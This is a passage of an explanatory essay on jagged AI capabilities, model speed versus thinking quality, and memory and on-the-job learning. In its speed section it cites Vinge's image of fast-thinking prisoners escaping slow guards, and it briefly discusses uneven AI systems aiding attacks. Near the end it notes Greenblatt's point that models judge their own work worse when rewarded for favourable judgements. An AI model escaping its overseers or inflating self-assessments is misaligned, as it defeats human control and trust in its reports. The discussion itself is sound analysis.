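| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was far above the human average at maths and well below it at the puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro was slightly above the average at the puzzles and more than two standard deviations above it at maths, so it would be a human-level machine of the kind Grace described if these were the only skills that mattered. Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only as an illustration, and two tests can't measure all of a model's abilities. The puzzle scores are also out of date. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the puzzles, has since verified a score of 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 75% for Gemini 3 Pro.

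The cap makes the index less suitable for measuring Grace's surplus. Once a model's best skills reach the cap of 3, further gains in them don't count. If the weaker skills then catch up, the index falls towards 0 even while the best skills improve further beyond human level.

Different models seem to be strong and weak at similar things. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight capabilities for several AI systems. Two Gemini 3 models had the highest overall level, but the systems' profiles had broadly the same shape. Factual knowledge, language and social understanding were among the strongest capabilities. Planning actions, working out the means to an end, and keeping track of objects out of sight were among the weakest. If this holds more widely, a firm can't easily make up for one system's weaknesses by buying another.

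*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 openly available models on text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with human data. Larger models scored higher on one of the two main dimensions, but they were not consistently closer to humans. In one task, the participant sees a series of items and has to notice when the current item matches the one a fixed number of steps earlier. Both people and models were sometimes fooled by a matching item that had appeared at nearly the right distance, but the models also raised far more false alarms than people did on ordinary items that should not have confused them.

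Tests are weakest in some areas that matter for practical work. Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in available tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition. A published profile may therefore miss the skill that most limits a system.

Researchers disagree about how long the unevenness will last. In her conference talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner argues that people should expect AI capabilities to remain extremely uneven. Morris and colleagues expect this too but acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself the skills it lacks. In the ten-skill model, a machine that doubled the growth rate of its slowest skill after year 8 would reach human level after about 9.1 years instead of 10, with a smaller surplus. It would not get there sooner because its second-slowest skill would still be at 99 in year 9.

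### What extra skill is worth

Skill beyond the human level may be useless in a given job. The supplier report needs correct sums, and a machine that gets them right gains nothing from also being able to multiply 50-digit numbers. Other skills are still useful beyond the human level. If the supplier publishes its accounts in Korean and is being sued in Portugal, a machine that reads both languages can use documents that the analyst would have to send to a translator.

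A surplus in one skill can also replace another skill altogether, in which case a machine's weakest skill is a poor guide to its output. Chess programs beat the best players by searching enormous numbers of positions, at a time when grandmasters probably still had better judgement of any single position. Go programs that could beat top professionals had flaws that much weaker players could exploit once they knew about them. In both games a machine won without matching every human skill that seemed necessary.

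In offices, surplus skill is harder to use because people often can't tell where a system is weak. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) treats this problem mathematically, starting from the observation that a model may answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks much the same. It cites a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that seemed similar. A model can therefore be very good on average and still be difficult to use productively.

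For example, suppose an analyst answers 100 short questions at half an hour each, 50 hours in all, and a model gets 90 of them right. If she knows which kinds of question it gets wrong, she can answer those ten herself in five hours and use the model's answers for the rest. If she doesn't know, she has to check every answer. At 20 minutes per check, plus five hours to redo the wrong answers, the work takes her about 38 hours. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but it saves her 45 hours in the first and about 12 in the second. A model could help by indicating when it is unsure, but Hou and colleagues found that most models' stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well than people's confidence does.

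A human-level machine could also exceed people without surpassing human level in any single skill. Morris and colleagues point out that no person is equally good at everything, which is why they compare models with groups of people. A machine that only matched a typical accountant at accounting, a typical lawyer at contract law and a typical programmer at programming would already have a wider range of skills than almost anyone. It could write the supplier report with the lawyer's likely objections in mind, and she might then find less to correct. The machine would have this advantage even if all its skills reached human level at the same time.

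### Machines that are competitive with a human

A different definition could avoid the surplus. Grace considered calling a machine human-level when it is "competitive with a human", with some skills superhuman and others missing. A firm could then ask whether it prefers the machine or the worker, without checking every skill.

She objected that ordinary equipment would qualify. A firm may pay more for a microscope than for a worker, so a microscope could be superhuman by this standard, even though it doesn't pursue goals, put large numbers of people out of work or shape the future. Those traits are the reasons people are interested in human-level AI, and equal value doesn't imply any of them.

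The objection works against a definition based only on value, because much of a microscope's value comes from the person who looks through it. It works less well against a definition that requires the machine to do the job without a person. OpenAI's Charter excludes the microscope by requiring a high degree of autonomy, but it doesn't require every human skill. That seems a reasonable fix, though it leaves OpenAI to decide which missing skills matter.

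### Effects that arrive before the last skill

Grace also warned that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any machine is technically human-level, because a machine may not need every human skill to have the predicted effects.

Suppose every job in the ten-skill model needs three skills, and there is one job for each possible set of three, or 120 jobs. A machine can do a job alone once all three skills have reached 100. It can do 1 of the jobs after six years, 10 after seven, 35 after eight and 56 after nine, which is nearly half of all jobs a year before human-level AI. The remaining 64 follow in the final year, so the model produces both early effects and a sudden change at the end. The average can also be misleading, because in year 7, when it passes the human mark, the machine can do only 8% of the jobs.

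Morris and colleagues suggest a similar pattern for real labour markets. They hypothesise that a system with very uneven abilities is more likely to complement workers, who remain valuable where it is weak, while a system with more even abilities may have little effect until it becomes cheaper than people and then replace them quickly. They also think that uneven systems could transform society before AI is generally human-level. But they expect this to require a minimum level of skills such as memory and planning, because a system that lacks them may have little effect however good it is at mathematics. Nobody knows what that minimum is, and Burnell and colleagues write that researchers still need to show how weaknesses in particular faculties affect practical work.

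For the same reason, some people consider human level the wrong threshold for judging risk. A system that can find and exploit flaws in software could endanger banks or power grids even if it can't plan a holiday or remember yesterday's conversation. A system might greatly speed up AI research mainly by programming, while people still choose which ideas to pursue. If people take precautions only once AI has every human skill, they may act well after the danger has appeared.

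Morris and colleagues argue that the weaker skills still matter because complex attacks seldom rely on a single skill, and a very uneven system may need a person to fill the gaps in its plan. Needing a person offers some protection against a system acting on its own, because the person might refuse or notice what is happening. It offers much less when the person wants the attack to succeed, since they can supply the missing skills and leave the rest to the machine.

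## Speed, and whether faster thinking can replace better thinking

A machine with only human skills could finish far more work than a person if it worked faster. But some problems need a better idea, and a machine that can't come up with it won't solve them by running faster. The benefit of extra speed therefore depends on the task as well as on how fast the machine is.

### Delay, serial speed and throughput

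Besides serial speed (how fast one copy gets through a chain of steps) and throughput (how much all copies finish together), users notice the delay before an answer begins. This delay includes any reasoning the model does first, which the user may never see. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, a page of measurements of OpenAI's flagship model, lists a delay of 2.46 seconds before the first token of the answer at the lowest reasoning setting.

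Write $d$ for the time before the model generates anything, $r$ for the number of reasoning tokens, $a$ for the number of answer tokens and $s$ for the speed in tokens per second. The whole answer then takes

$$T = d + \frac{r + a}{s}$$

If a model starts after a one-second delay and generates 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer at 50 tokens per second, the user waits 51 seconds for the full answer. Doubling the generation speed cuts this to 26 seconds, while halving the delay saves only half a second. The delay matters more in spoken conversation, where a 25-token reply takes one second to start and only half a second to generate.

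Faster services mostly improve $s$. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, the service produces more output tokens per second, but with no comparable gain in the time to the first token. That time also grows with the length of the input. Epoch AI's *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling* measured it for four models with reasoning switched off. Each additional block of text added more delay than the previous one for the two GPT-5.6 models, but a close to constant delay for the two Claude models.

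An operator has to trade serial speed against throughput on the same chips. To generate each token, a chip has to move the model's weights from memory to the circuits that do the calculations, and one such transfer can serve many users at once. Serving more users together produces more tokens per chip in total, but each user gets them more slowly. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026), in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, compare this to choosing between a bus and a Ferrari. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) models the tradeoff mathematically and calculates the highest serial speed available at each cost per token.

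The chipmaker Cerebras describes a crossover point beyond which adding chips makes a single model slower, because the chips spend too much time passing data to one another. An operator with a large budget can therefore multiply throughput almost at will, but increasing serial speed is much harder.

### How fast current models write

Leading models generate about 50 tokens per second at their standard settings. Artificial Analysis measured 53.7 for GPT-6 Astra, close to the speed given earlier for Claude Opus 5. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* explains that such figures exclude the delay before the first text arrives. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* lists 78.1 tokens per second for a leading Chinese model.

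Specialised services are much faster. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* announced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous top model, that generates up to 750 tokens per second on Cerebras chips. International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Climb to $237* reports that GPT-6 Astra now has an Ultrafast mode too, up to eight times as fast as its standard mode. Kimi K2.6, an openly available model, reached 981 tokens per second on Cerebras chips in May, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model*.

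The table converts these speeds into words, at three quarters of a word per token, and sets them beside rough estimates for an adult.

| Writer or reader | Tokens per second | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Person typing | | about 40 |
| Person speaking | | about 150 |
| Person reading silently | | about 240 |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 53.7 | 2,400 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.1 | 3,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | up to about 430 | 19,000 |
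| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 34,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips | 981 | 44,000 |

At its standard speed, GPT-6 Astra writes ten times as fast as most people read, so more speed helps a reader very little unless most of the text is reasoning or code that nobody reads closely.

Extra speed has become cheaper. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported that the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6 cost up to six times the standard price at launch, for 2.5 times the speed. Anthropic now charges double for the same advertised gain on Claude Fable 5.2. Because fast mode also produces more text per hour, running the model continuously would have cost up to 15 times as much per hour as standard mode on Opus 4.6, and costs five times as much on Fable 5.2.

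But customers don't always get the advertised speed. Xie and colleagues report that fast mode on Opus 4.6 at first delivered more than 100 tokens per second, compared with about 40 in standard mode, but later slowed to about 70.

Cerebras is fast because it uses a whole silicon wafer as one chip, with 44 gigabytes of memory beside the computing circuits, so the weights travel only a short distance. A current graphics processor has about 288 gigabytes, but most of its data travels further. With less memory, the wafer can hold less of a model and serve fewer users at once. Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for one Cerebras system cost about $450,000. Ordinary chips are also improving, especially at high speeds. According to the same article, Nvidia's newer GB300 systems have 20 times the throughput of its older H100 chips when each user gets 40 tokens per second, and 100 times when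 each user gets 120.

### Why tokens per second are not thinking speed

GPT-6 Astra writes 2,400 words a minute and a person speaks 150, so the model produces words 16 times as fast. This ratio does not measure how fast either of them thinks. A person may decide at a glance what takes a model pages of reasoning, or spend a week on a sentence that the model writes immediately.

Models also differ in how many tokens they use for the same work. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on its index of coding agents while using fewer tokens than any other agent in the index. If two models generate tokens at the same speed, the one that uses half as many finishes the same work in roughly half the time.

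Comparing the hardware is even more misleading, because a chip's clock speed is a poor guide to how fast a mind running on it would think. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with processors that run at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Yet at 50 tokens per second, a language model takes 40 million of those cycles to produce each token. The brain makes up for slow parts by using a huge number of them at once, and Bostrom notes that anything it does in under a second can involve little more than a hundred sequential steps.

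Finally, generating text faster doesn't speed up a whole task by the same factor, because tasks involve other steps too. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) reports the company's own tests of a mode that OpenAI advertises as up to 14 times as fast as standard. On GDPval, a set of knowledge-work tasks, the whole job went only 5.6 times as fast. If text generation did speed up 14-fold, it must have taken about 88% of the original time, with the other 12% spent on steps that didn't speed up, such as running tools and loading files. The company also ran Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions. GPT-5.6 Sol finished it in 11 hours and 11 minutes, and Claude Fable 5 in 78 hours and 27 minutes, with similar accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore seven times as fast overall, although it generated tokens 11 times as fast. Cerebras sells the chips and chose the tests,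 so these ratios may be on the favourable side.

To compare a machine's speed with a person's, one would ideally time both on the same task at the same quality.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book of that name. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, however much time they have.

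His example of pure speed is a whole brain emulation, a computer copy of a human brain detailed enough to behave like the original. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes the passage. At 10,000 times human speed the emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The outside world would seem almost frozen to it, and Bostrom imagines an emulation at 10,000 times speed watching a dropped teacup fall for several hours. (A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, so an hour and a quarter would be closer.)

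Grace's notes on the chapter, *Superintelligence 5*, compare one person at ten times normal speed with ten people at normal speed. The fast person can find a fact on the internet ten times sooner than one person at normal speed, while ten people searching in parallel are only slightly quicker. A group can also work only on tasks that it can divide, and its members lose time communicating. Grace infers that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group at any task the group can do. She considers a possible exception, since people in a group bring different knowledge and approaches, but replies that a single fast mind could try different approaches one after another. A group of copies of one model would have little of this advantage, because the copies all start with the same knowledge.

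The discussion below her notes raises the question of how much extra thinking is worth. One commenter had counted major advances in science and technology and claimed that the number per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He blamed the way science is organised, since researchers can read only a tiny share of what others publish. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The commenters had only loose evidence, but which explanation is right matters for a fast mind. If the trouble is that nobody can keep up with the literature, a mind that reads a book in seconds could avoid much of that trouble, but it would still have to solve the remaining problems if they are harder.

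Bostrom also thought that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. A fast mind could, for example, use its extra time to design a better one. So speed might lead to quality even if it can't directly replace it.

### The dog that thinks for a thousand years

Vinge (1993), a science-fiction writer and computer scientist, was much less impressed by speed. In *Technological Singularity*, he used the term "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that runs very fast, and "strong superhumanity" for a mind that is better in kind. He asked about a dog's mind that had been greatly sped up: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

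More thinking time helps only a mind that can make some progress on a problem and build on it later. A dog can't state a hypothesis, test it and write down the result, so after a century of thinking it would probably be roughly where it started.

With enough speed, a human-level mind could in principle achieve anything that a person of the same ability would achieve with enough time. The example of a sped-up dog mind shows that every mind has a limit that speed can't raise, but for a human-level mind that limit is far above what people achieve in a normal career. The limit hardly matters for office work, because people already do that work at ordinary speed.

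But this argument requires the machine to be human-level at every skill the task needs. A model with uneven abilities could be excellent at most of these skills but, like the dog, lack one that more speed can't supply. If it can't tell a reliable source from an unreliable one, running it faster produces more reports based on bad sources. The argument also depends on which humans the machine matches. A machine that matches the median physicist might run for centuries of its own time without having the idea that an exceptional physicist has in a year.

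Vinge suggested a further limit, that after a few thousand years a mind of fixed capacity would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. At a million times human speed, 3,000 years pass in about 26 hours, so this would be a serious problem for Bostrom's fastest emulation. It would matter less at 60 times human speed, because 3,000 years would then take 50 years and the owner would surely have replaced the machine by then.

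Vinge thought that even weak superhumanity could be dangerous. He asked readers to imagine being locked up by guards who think a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners would find a way out. A mind that is faster than ours but no better in kind can therefore be very hard to control.

### The speed explosion

If fast machines can design faster machines, speed might feed on itself. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traces the idea of a "speed explosion" to Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and quotes a short version that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and that AI of human-level ability takes over the design. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

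$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

After four years, speed would have doubled infinitely many times. Chalmers regards speed and intelligence as independent, so a speed explosion could happen without any gain in intelligence. But he also considers a case where each machine is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the last. After ten generations, the machines would be about 1,000 times as fast and 2.6 times as intelligent as the original.

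Chalmers acknowledges that physics rules out infinite speed, but he doubts that human thinking is anywhere near the physical limits. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, points to an obstacle that would arise sooner, the time needed to build the computers. If each generation also requires six months of construction that thinking can't shorten, ten doublings take nine years instead of four, and no later doubling takes less than six months. Progress would still be extraordinarily fast, but speed would never become infinite. Yudkowsky later marked his article as obsolete and stopped endorsing the argument.

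A modest version of the loop already exists. International Business Times reports that OpenAI used internal models to help optimise how its systems run on Nvidia chips. It is unclear how much of the eightfold speed of GPT-6 Astra's Ultrafast mode came from this.

### How speed becomes quality

A fast machine can use the time it saves to improve its answer, most simply by reasoning for longer. GPT-6 Astra has five effort settings, which mainly change how much it reasons. Artificial Analysis scored each setting on an index that combines ten tests.

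| Effort setting | Index score |
|---|---|
| Low | 46 |
| Medium | 50 |
| High | 51 |
| Extra high | 52 |
| Max | 53 |

Raising the effort setting from lowest to highest increases the average cost per task from $0.82 to $3.26 and the index score by seven points. More than half of that gain comes from the first step, and each later step adds only one point. Artificial Analysis put GPT-6 Astra six points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, so changing the effort setting matters about as much as moving to the next generation of model. To that extent, more thinking can replace better thinking, but with diminishing returns.

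Longer reasoning doesn't help on some tasks. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026) tested models on translation and found that reasoning tokens made them more expensive to run without improving the output. Scores on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, were slightly over one percentage point lower with the extra tokens. Perhaps translating an ordinary sentence involves fewer steps that a model can check and correct than writing a proof or a program does.

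Another way to use speed is to make many attempts and keep the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A model that solves a problem only 5% of the time would have a 95% chance of at least one success in 60 attempts. A fast model could therefore make up for a low success rate by trying many times, if two assumptions hold.

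One assumption is that the model can solve every problem. Suppose instead that it solves half of the problems 10% of the time and can never solve the other half. Its average success rate is still 5%, but 60 attempts now succeed on only about 50% of the problems. Making 6,000 attempts would do no better, just as speeding up the dog's mind in Vinge's example would not produce human insight.

The other assumption is that somebody can recognise the right answer. If 5% of a model's attempts are correct, and a checker accepts all of those but also 10% of the wrong ones, only about 34% of the accepted answers are correct. Making more attempts doesn't change that share, but a checker that accepts just 1% of wrong answers raises it to 84%. Improving the checker can therefore help more than speeding up the model. Programmers can often run tests on their code, and mathematicians can have software verify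 a formal proof, but nobody can run a test to find out whether a business strategy is sound.

Speed can also improve quality by allowing more rounds of learning from results. According to OpenAI, its researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and check the results the next morning, and Ultrafast mode now lets them repeat this cycle several times in a working day. Five rounds in sequence can achieve more than five experiments started together, because each can use what the previous one found. This gain depends on serial speed, so running more copies can't provide it. Sotala points out that even a mind only 10% faster than its rival gains more than a month every year.

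Some buyers already choose speed over skill. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, spent 80% of its AI budget in April 2026 on the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6. When the more capable Opus 4.7 came out without a fast mode, many of the firm's engineers refused to switch. Xie and colleagues, who write for the firm, concluded that developers prefer faster tokens to smarter ones once a model is intelligent enough. But this is one firm's experience with work that is easy to test, and it doesn't show how intelligent a model must be before speed matters more in other jobs.

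### RE-Bench: humans and agents with more time

In 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, compared how much humans and AI gain from extra time. Its benchmark, RE-Bench, has seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning engineering, such as making a program run faster on a graphics processor. Each task comes with a working but poor solution, which scores 0, and a strong reference solution scores 1. Sixty-one human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. The best agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, two leading models of that year. They could divide their total time among several attempts, and only the best attempt counted.

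| Total time per task | Best agents compared with human experts |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | About four times the experts' score |
| 8 hours | Slightly below the experts |
| 32 hours | About half the experts' score |

The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as the experts, which helps explain their early lead. After that, the agents improved slowly while the experts kept gaining. Automatic scoring should have favoured the agents, because it lets a fast system discard its failures, but they apparently ran out of good ideas.

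For the 32-hour human result, METR took the best of several eight-hour attempts by different experts, so the human gain between 8 and 32 hours also came from selection. Experts differ from one another more than repeated runs of one model do, which may be why selecting among them helped more. If so, Grace's exception for diverse groups matters more in practice than she suggested.

Both models are now two years out of date, so the point at which the experts overtook the agents has probably moved a long way. The pattern of quick early gains that level off is more likely to have lasted, and GPT-6 Astra's scores at different effort settings seem to follow a similar pattern. But those scores cover only models, so they can't show whether people still gain more than machines from extra time.

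### The supplier report at 60 times the speed

GPT-6 Astra writes 60 times as fast as a person who types 40 words a minute. Suppose a machine were also 60 times as fast as the analyst at everything she does for the supplier report, including reading and thinking. It would finish her 30 hours of active work in half an hour, but the 10 hours of waiting would not get shorter.

Whether a current model could finish in half an hour depends on how much it has to write. At 53.7 tokens per second, it can generate about 97,000 tokens in that time, or 72,000 words, for about $5 at $50 per million output tokens. That is enough for two 10,000-word drafts and 52,000 words of notes and reasoning. If the job took a million tokens, the model would need more than five hours, making it less than six times as fast as the analyst. In Ultrafast mode, a million tokens would take about 40 minutes.

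The machine could also use all 30 hours to write 60 versions of the report. Software could compare the figures in each version with the supplier's accounts and discard any version with wrong sums. But it couldn't determine which version correctly predicted whether the supplier would fail, and the manager is unlikely to read all 60 to decide.

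## Memory, and the difference between recall and learning on the job

A machine that reads a supplier's accounts in a few minutes saves an analyst days of reading. But the analyst also learns from doing that reading, and she will probably read next quarter's accounts differently because of it. To match her over a year of reports, a machine has to remember what it has read and also get better at the job.

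### Four places to keep information

| Store | Where machines do better than people | Where they fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge in the weights | Far more facts, languages and subjects than one person knows | Stops at the end of training, and the model sometimes invents facts |
| Context window | Up to a million tokens, word for word | Accuracy falls as it fills, and a new session starts without it |
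| Notes and search | Fast search of huge archives, and every copy can read the notes | Finds only what somebody wrote down and the search matches |
| Lasting learning from experience | Every copy could share it | Mostly missing once a model is in use |

AI models' clearest advantage is the knowledge in their weights. Transformer's January 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn* suggests that they may hold more raw knowledge than 100,000 people combined. It gives no basis for that number, but no single person has read as widely. The models' recall is less reliable. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 four of six points for producing ideas and words fluently from memory, and none of four for avoiding invented facts.

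The context window is also much larger than human working memory, which Bostrom put at four or five chunks of information, though one chunk can be a whole familiar idea.

Notes and search work by copying text into the model's context window when the model needs it. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a database for relevant passages and adds them to the user's question. Chatbots that seem to remember their users rely on a similar method. According to an article in Transformer, Claude keeps information from past chats in a separate database and consults it like an attached file. The article compares the model to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

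Lasting learning would change the model itself, so that it did later work better without looking anything up. Burnell and colleagues treat learning and memory as separate faculties, because a system can fail at one and not the other. A chatbot that keeps making the same mistake after a correction has failed to learn, while one that applies the correction all afternoon but repeats the mistake the next day has learned and then forgotten. Today's models more often fail in the second way. Burnell and colleagues also count forgetting as a useful ability, since an agent whose notes still contain a supplier's old delivery terms may do worse than one with no notes.

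They judge memory by how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever mechanism it uses. An employer would probably agree, but this makes memory harder to test. For example, if a system can search the internet during a test on historical events, the test measures how well it searches.

### The case for a machine advantage

Before language models, writers on machine intelligence expected memory to be one of its strengths. In the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom argued that a machine could have a larger working memory, which might let it grasp at once relationships that people can only work through step by step. He also argued that it could store more in the long term, citing one estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits, far less than a cheap smartphone did in 2014.

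Copying adds to this advantage. Sotala points out that a person needs two to three decades before they can do productive work, and that raising a child in the United States cost at least $216,000 over 18 years. Copying a trained machine costs only the hardware to run it on. Machines might also share single skills as modules, so that all of them could have a skill once one had mastered it. Bostrom imagined a billion copies of a program synchronising their databases, so that each would know whatever any of them had learned in the past hour.

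Exact copying and large stores of text both work today as they described. The benefit Bostrom expected from a bigger working memory is less certain, because models become less accurate as their context window fills.

Sharing skills only partly works. Sotala noted that it depends on minds being easy to understand and modify, and neural networks mostly aren't. A network uses the same weights for many purposes, so training it on something new can overwrite what it learned before. Researchers have known about this "catastrophic forgetting" for more than 35 years, and Transformer reports some evidence that it may be worse in larger language models.

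The closest thing to Sotala's modules is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. An adapter is about the size of a short phone video, so a company can easily copy it to every machine that runs the same model. But LoRA suits small changes better than large new skills. Transformer compares it to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which could never turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

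Copies of a model don't synchronise hourly either, except by exchanging text. Bostrom warned that minds could swap memories directly only if they stored them in the same format. Copies of one model do share a format, but they have little to swap because their weights don't change while they work.

### A year of reading

Suppose the analyst reads 250 words a minute for 4 hours a day, 230 days a year. She reads 60,000 words a day and 13.8 million words a year. At 0.75 words per token, that is 18.4 million tokens, or about 18 context windows of a million tokens each.

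A machine could read all of the year's reading for about $147 at the price of Claude Fable 5.2, but it could hold at most about a twentieth of it at once. If its notes on the year took up a tenth of its context window, leaving the rest free for work, they would be 100,000 tokens long. Each 500-word page would have to summarize 92,000 words, about the length of a novel.

The analyst also forgets nearly everything she reads. Her reading for the year comes to about 590 million bits as plain text, more than half of Bostrom's estimate for everything she knows. So she also compresses what she reads, much more than the machine has to.

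But the two kinds of compression keep different things. Written notes work well for facts that somebody recognised as important at the time, such as the supplier's change of auditor in March or the manager's preference for seeing the summary first. They are easy to check and correct, and a colleague or another copy of the model can use them immediately. They tend to lose the reasons behind decisions, failed attempts, and details that matter only later. If the supplier's new auditor is caught up in a scandal two years from now, a note reading "accounts audited, no problems" is useless.

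A machine can recover some of this if it keeps the original documents and has a reason to search them. The analyst may see the auditor's name in a newspaper and remember it without searching. A machine would need an instruction to compare the news with its archive, and although that instruction is easy to write, somebody has to think of it first.

Her experience also changes her judgement in ways she might struggle to write down. After reading a few hundred explanations for late deliveries, she may sense which ones mean the supplier is short of cash. She could put some of that in a note ("be suspicious when the explanation changes twice in a month"), but probably not all of it.

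### Long contexts and search as substitutes

Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", meaning the use of a strong ability to compensate for a weak one. A long context window compensates for the inability to store new memories, for example when a programmer loads an entire codebase at the start of every session. Search compensates for unreliable recall of what is in the weights and for the lack of any memory of the model's own experience. They think the resulting system looks more general than it is, and that people misled by this will misjudge how close AGI is.

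They object that long contexts are inefficient, expensive and liable to overload the model's attention, and that the method breaks down when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. Input for an agent working with a full window on Claude Fable 5.2 would cost $8 per round, or $800 for 100 rounds. If stored text were ten times cheaper, as it is on Claude Opus 5, the 100 rounds would cost about $80, which is affordable for a supplier report but too expensive for answering a routine email.

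The claim about weeks of context has less support, because Hendrycks and colleagues argue for it but don't test it. Their tests of long-term storage include recalling an address from earlier in the day, describing a film seen last weekend, and formatting a balance sheet to a standard the user explained that week. Software that saves notes could probably recall the address, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage may reflect the limits of the model more than those of the products built on it. In the reading tests, GPT-5 gained the point for long documents that GPT-4 had lost partly because of its small context window. Larger windows therefore helped with the material in front of the model, but not with remembering it afterwards.

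Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in an interview that a model may lose accuracy in long contexts if developers trained it on short ones. Patel quotes the interview in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. If Amodei is right, training on longer contexts should help, but it would cost more. Patel concludes, more pessimistically, that practice on short tasks doesn't fully prepare a model for long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into the remark.

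### Patel's argument about employees

Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned with what counts as general intelligence. Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast on AI, asks instead why companies don't get more work out of models that are already capable, and answers that models don't improve with practice. He spent more than 100 hours building tools to tidy up transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, all short language tasks that should suit a language model. He rated the results 5 out of 10 and still hired a person to rewrite the transcripts, because a person would learn what he liked.

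Patel uses the analogy of a saxophone lesson in which a student is sent away after making a mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play the piece without having practiced. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become, yet Patel says it is the only way users can teach a model.

He grants that models learn within a session. When he writes an essay with one, its suggestions are bad for about four paragraphs, then start to improve as it picks up his style from his corrections. The model loses this by the next session, and summaries of the session don't save enough of it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would sometimes undo an improvement he had worked out with it earlier because the summary had left out the reason for it.

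Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that even in that case white-collar jobs would be automated within five years, because firms could easily collect training data on each task. So they disagreed about the value of existing models.

The saxophone analogy overstates the problem in one respect. Patel's students are beginners, but a language model starts out skilled. A professional saxophonist can read a page of notes about tonight's arrangement and play it well. Written notes can likewise give a skilled model the facts it is missing, and many things a new employee learns are facts of this kind, such as where the files are and who has to approve the report. The analogy fits better when the model lacks a skill, such as judging what will amuse Patel's audience.

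### Longer windows, retraining and pooled experience

Patel himself raises the objection that the roughly six months employees take to become useful could be fitted into the context window. At the analyst's pace, six months of reading comes to 9.2 million tokens, so the window would have to grow about ninefold. Meetings, screens and phone calls would add more, and video fills a window far faster than text. Windows have not grown steadily, either. Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old Google model, could already take in two million tokens.

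Patel thinks a bigger context window would still be the wrong solution. A memory store that grows with every user and every day becomes too expensive, and he suspects that people generalise well partly because they compress what they learn. He also considers it a waste that models are exposed to how thousands of organisations work and retain none of it.

Retraining would put the experience into the weights. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in a reply to Patel's essay that this could closely resemble how people learn. People see from a colleague's reaction or the result whether something went well, and adjust. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, could use the same signals. Greenblatt thinks AI systems are worse at this than people in two measurable ways. They learn less from each example, and they are worse at judging their own work, especially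 once training rewards them for a favourable judgement. He regards both as differences of degree that are already shrinking.

Ordinary jobs provide few examples, so how much a system learns from each one matters a great deal. Patel says models need about a million times as much data during training as people do. In programming, developers can make up for this by letting a thousand copies attempt the same problem in identical test environments, but nobody can rerun an election or a court case a thousand times. The analyst writes four reports a year, so her manager's reactions would give a machine four examples a year.

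Greenblatt's other objection is that the inability to learn on the job often isn't what holds models back. In mid-2025 they still failed at many programming tasks because they got confused or worked badly as agents, and better memory wouldn't have fixed that. He thought a little retraining would have been enough for Patel's podcast tasks, but no company had made this easy for customers.

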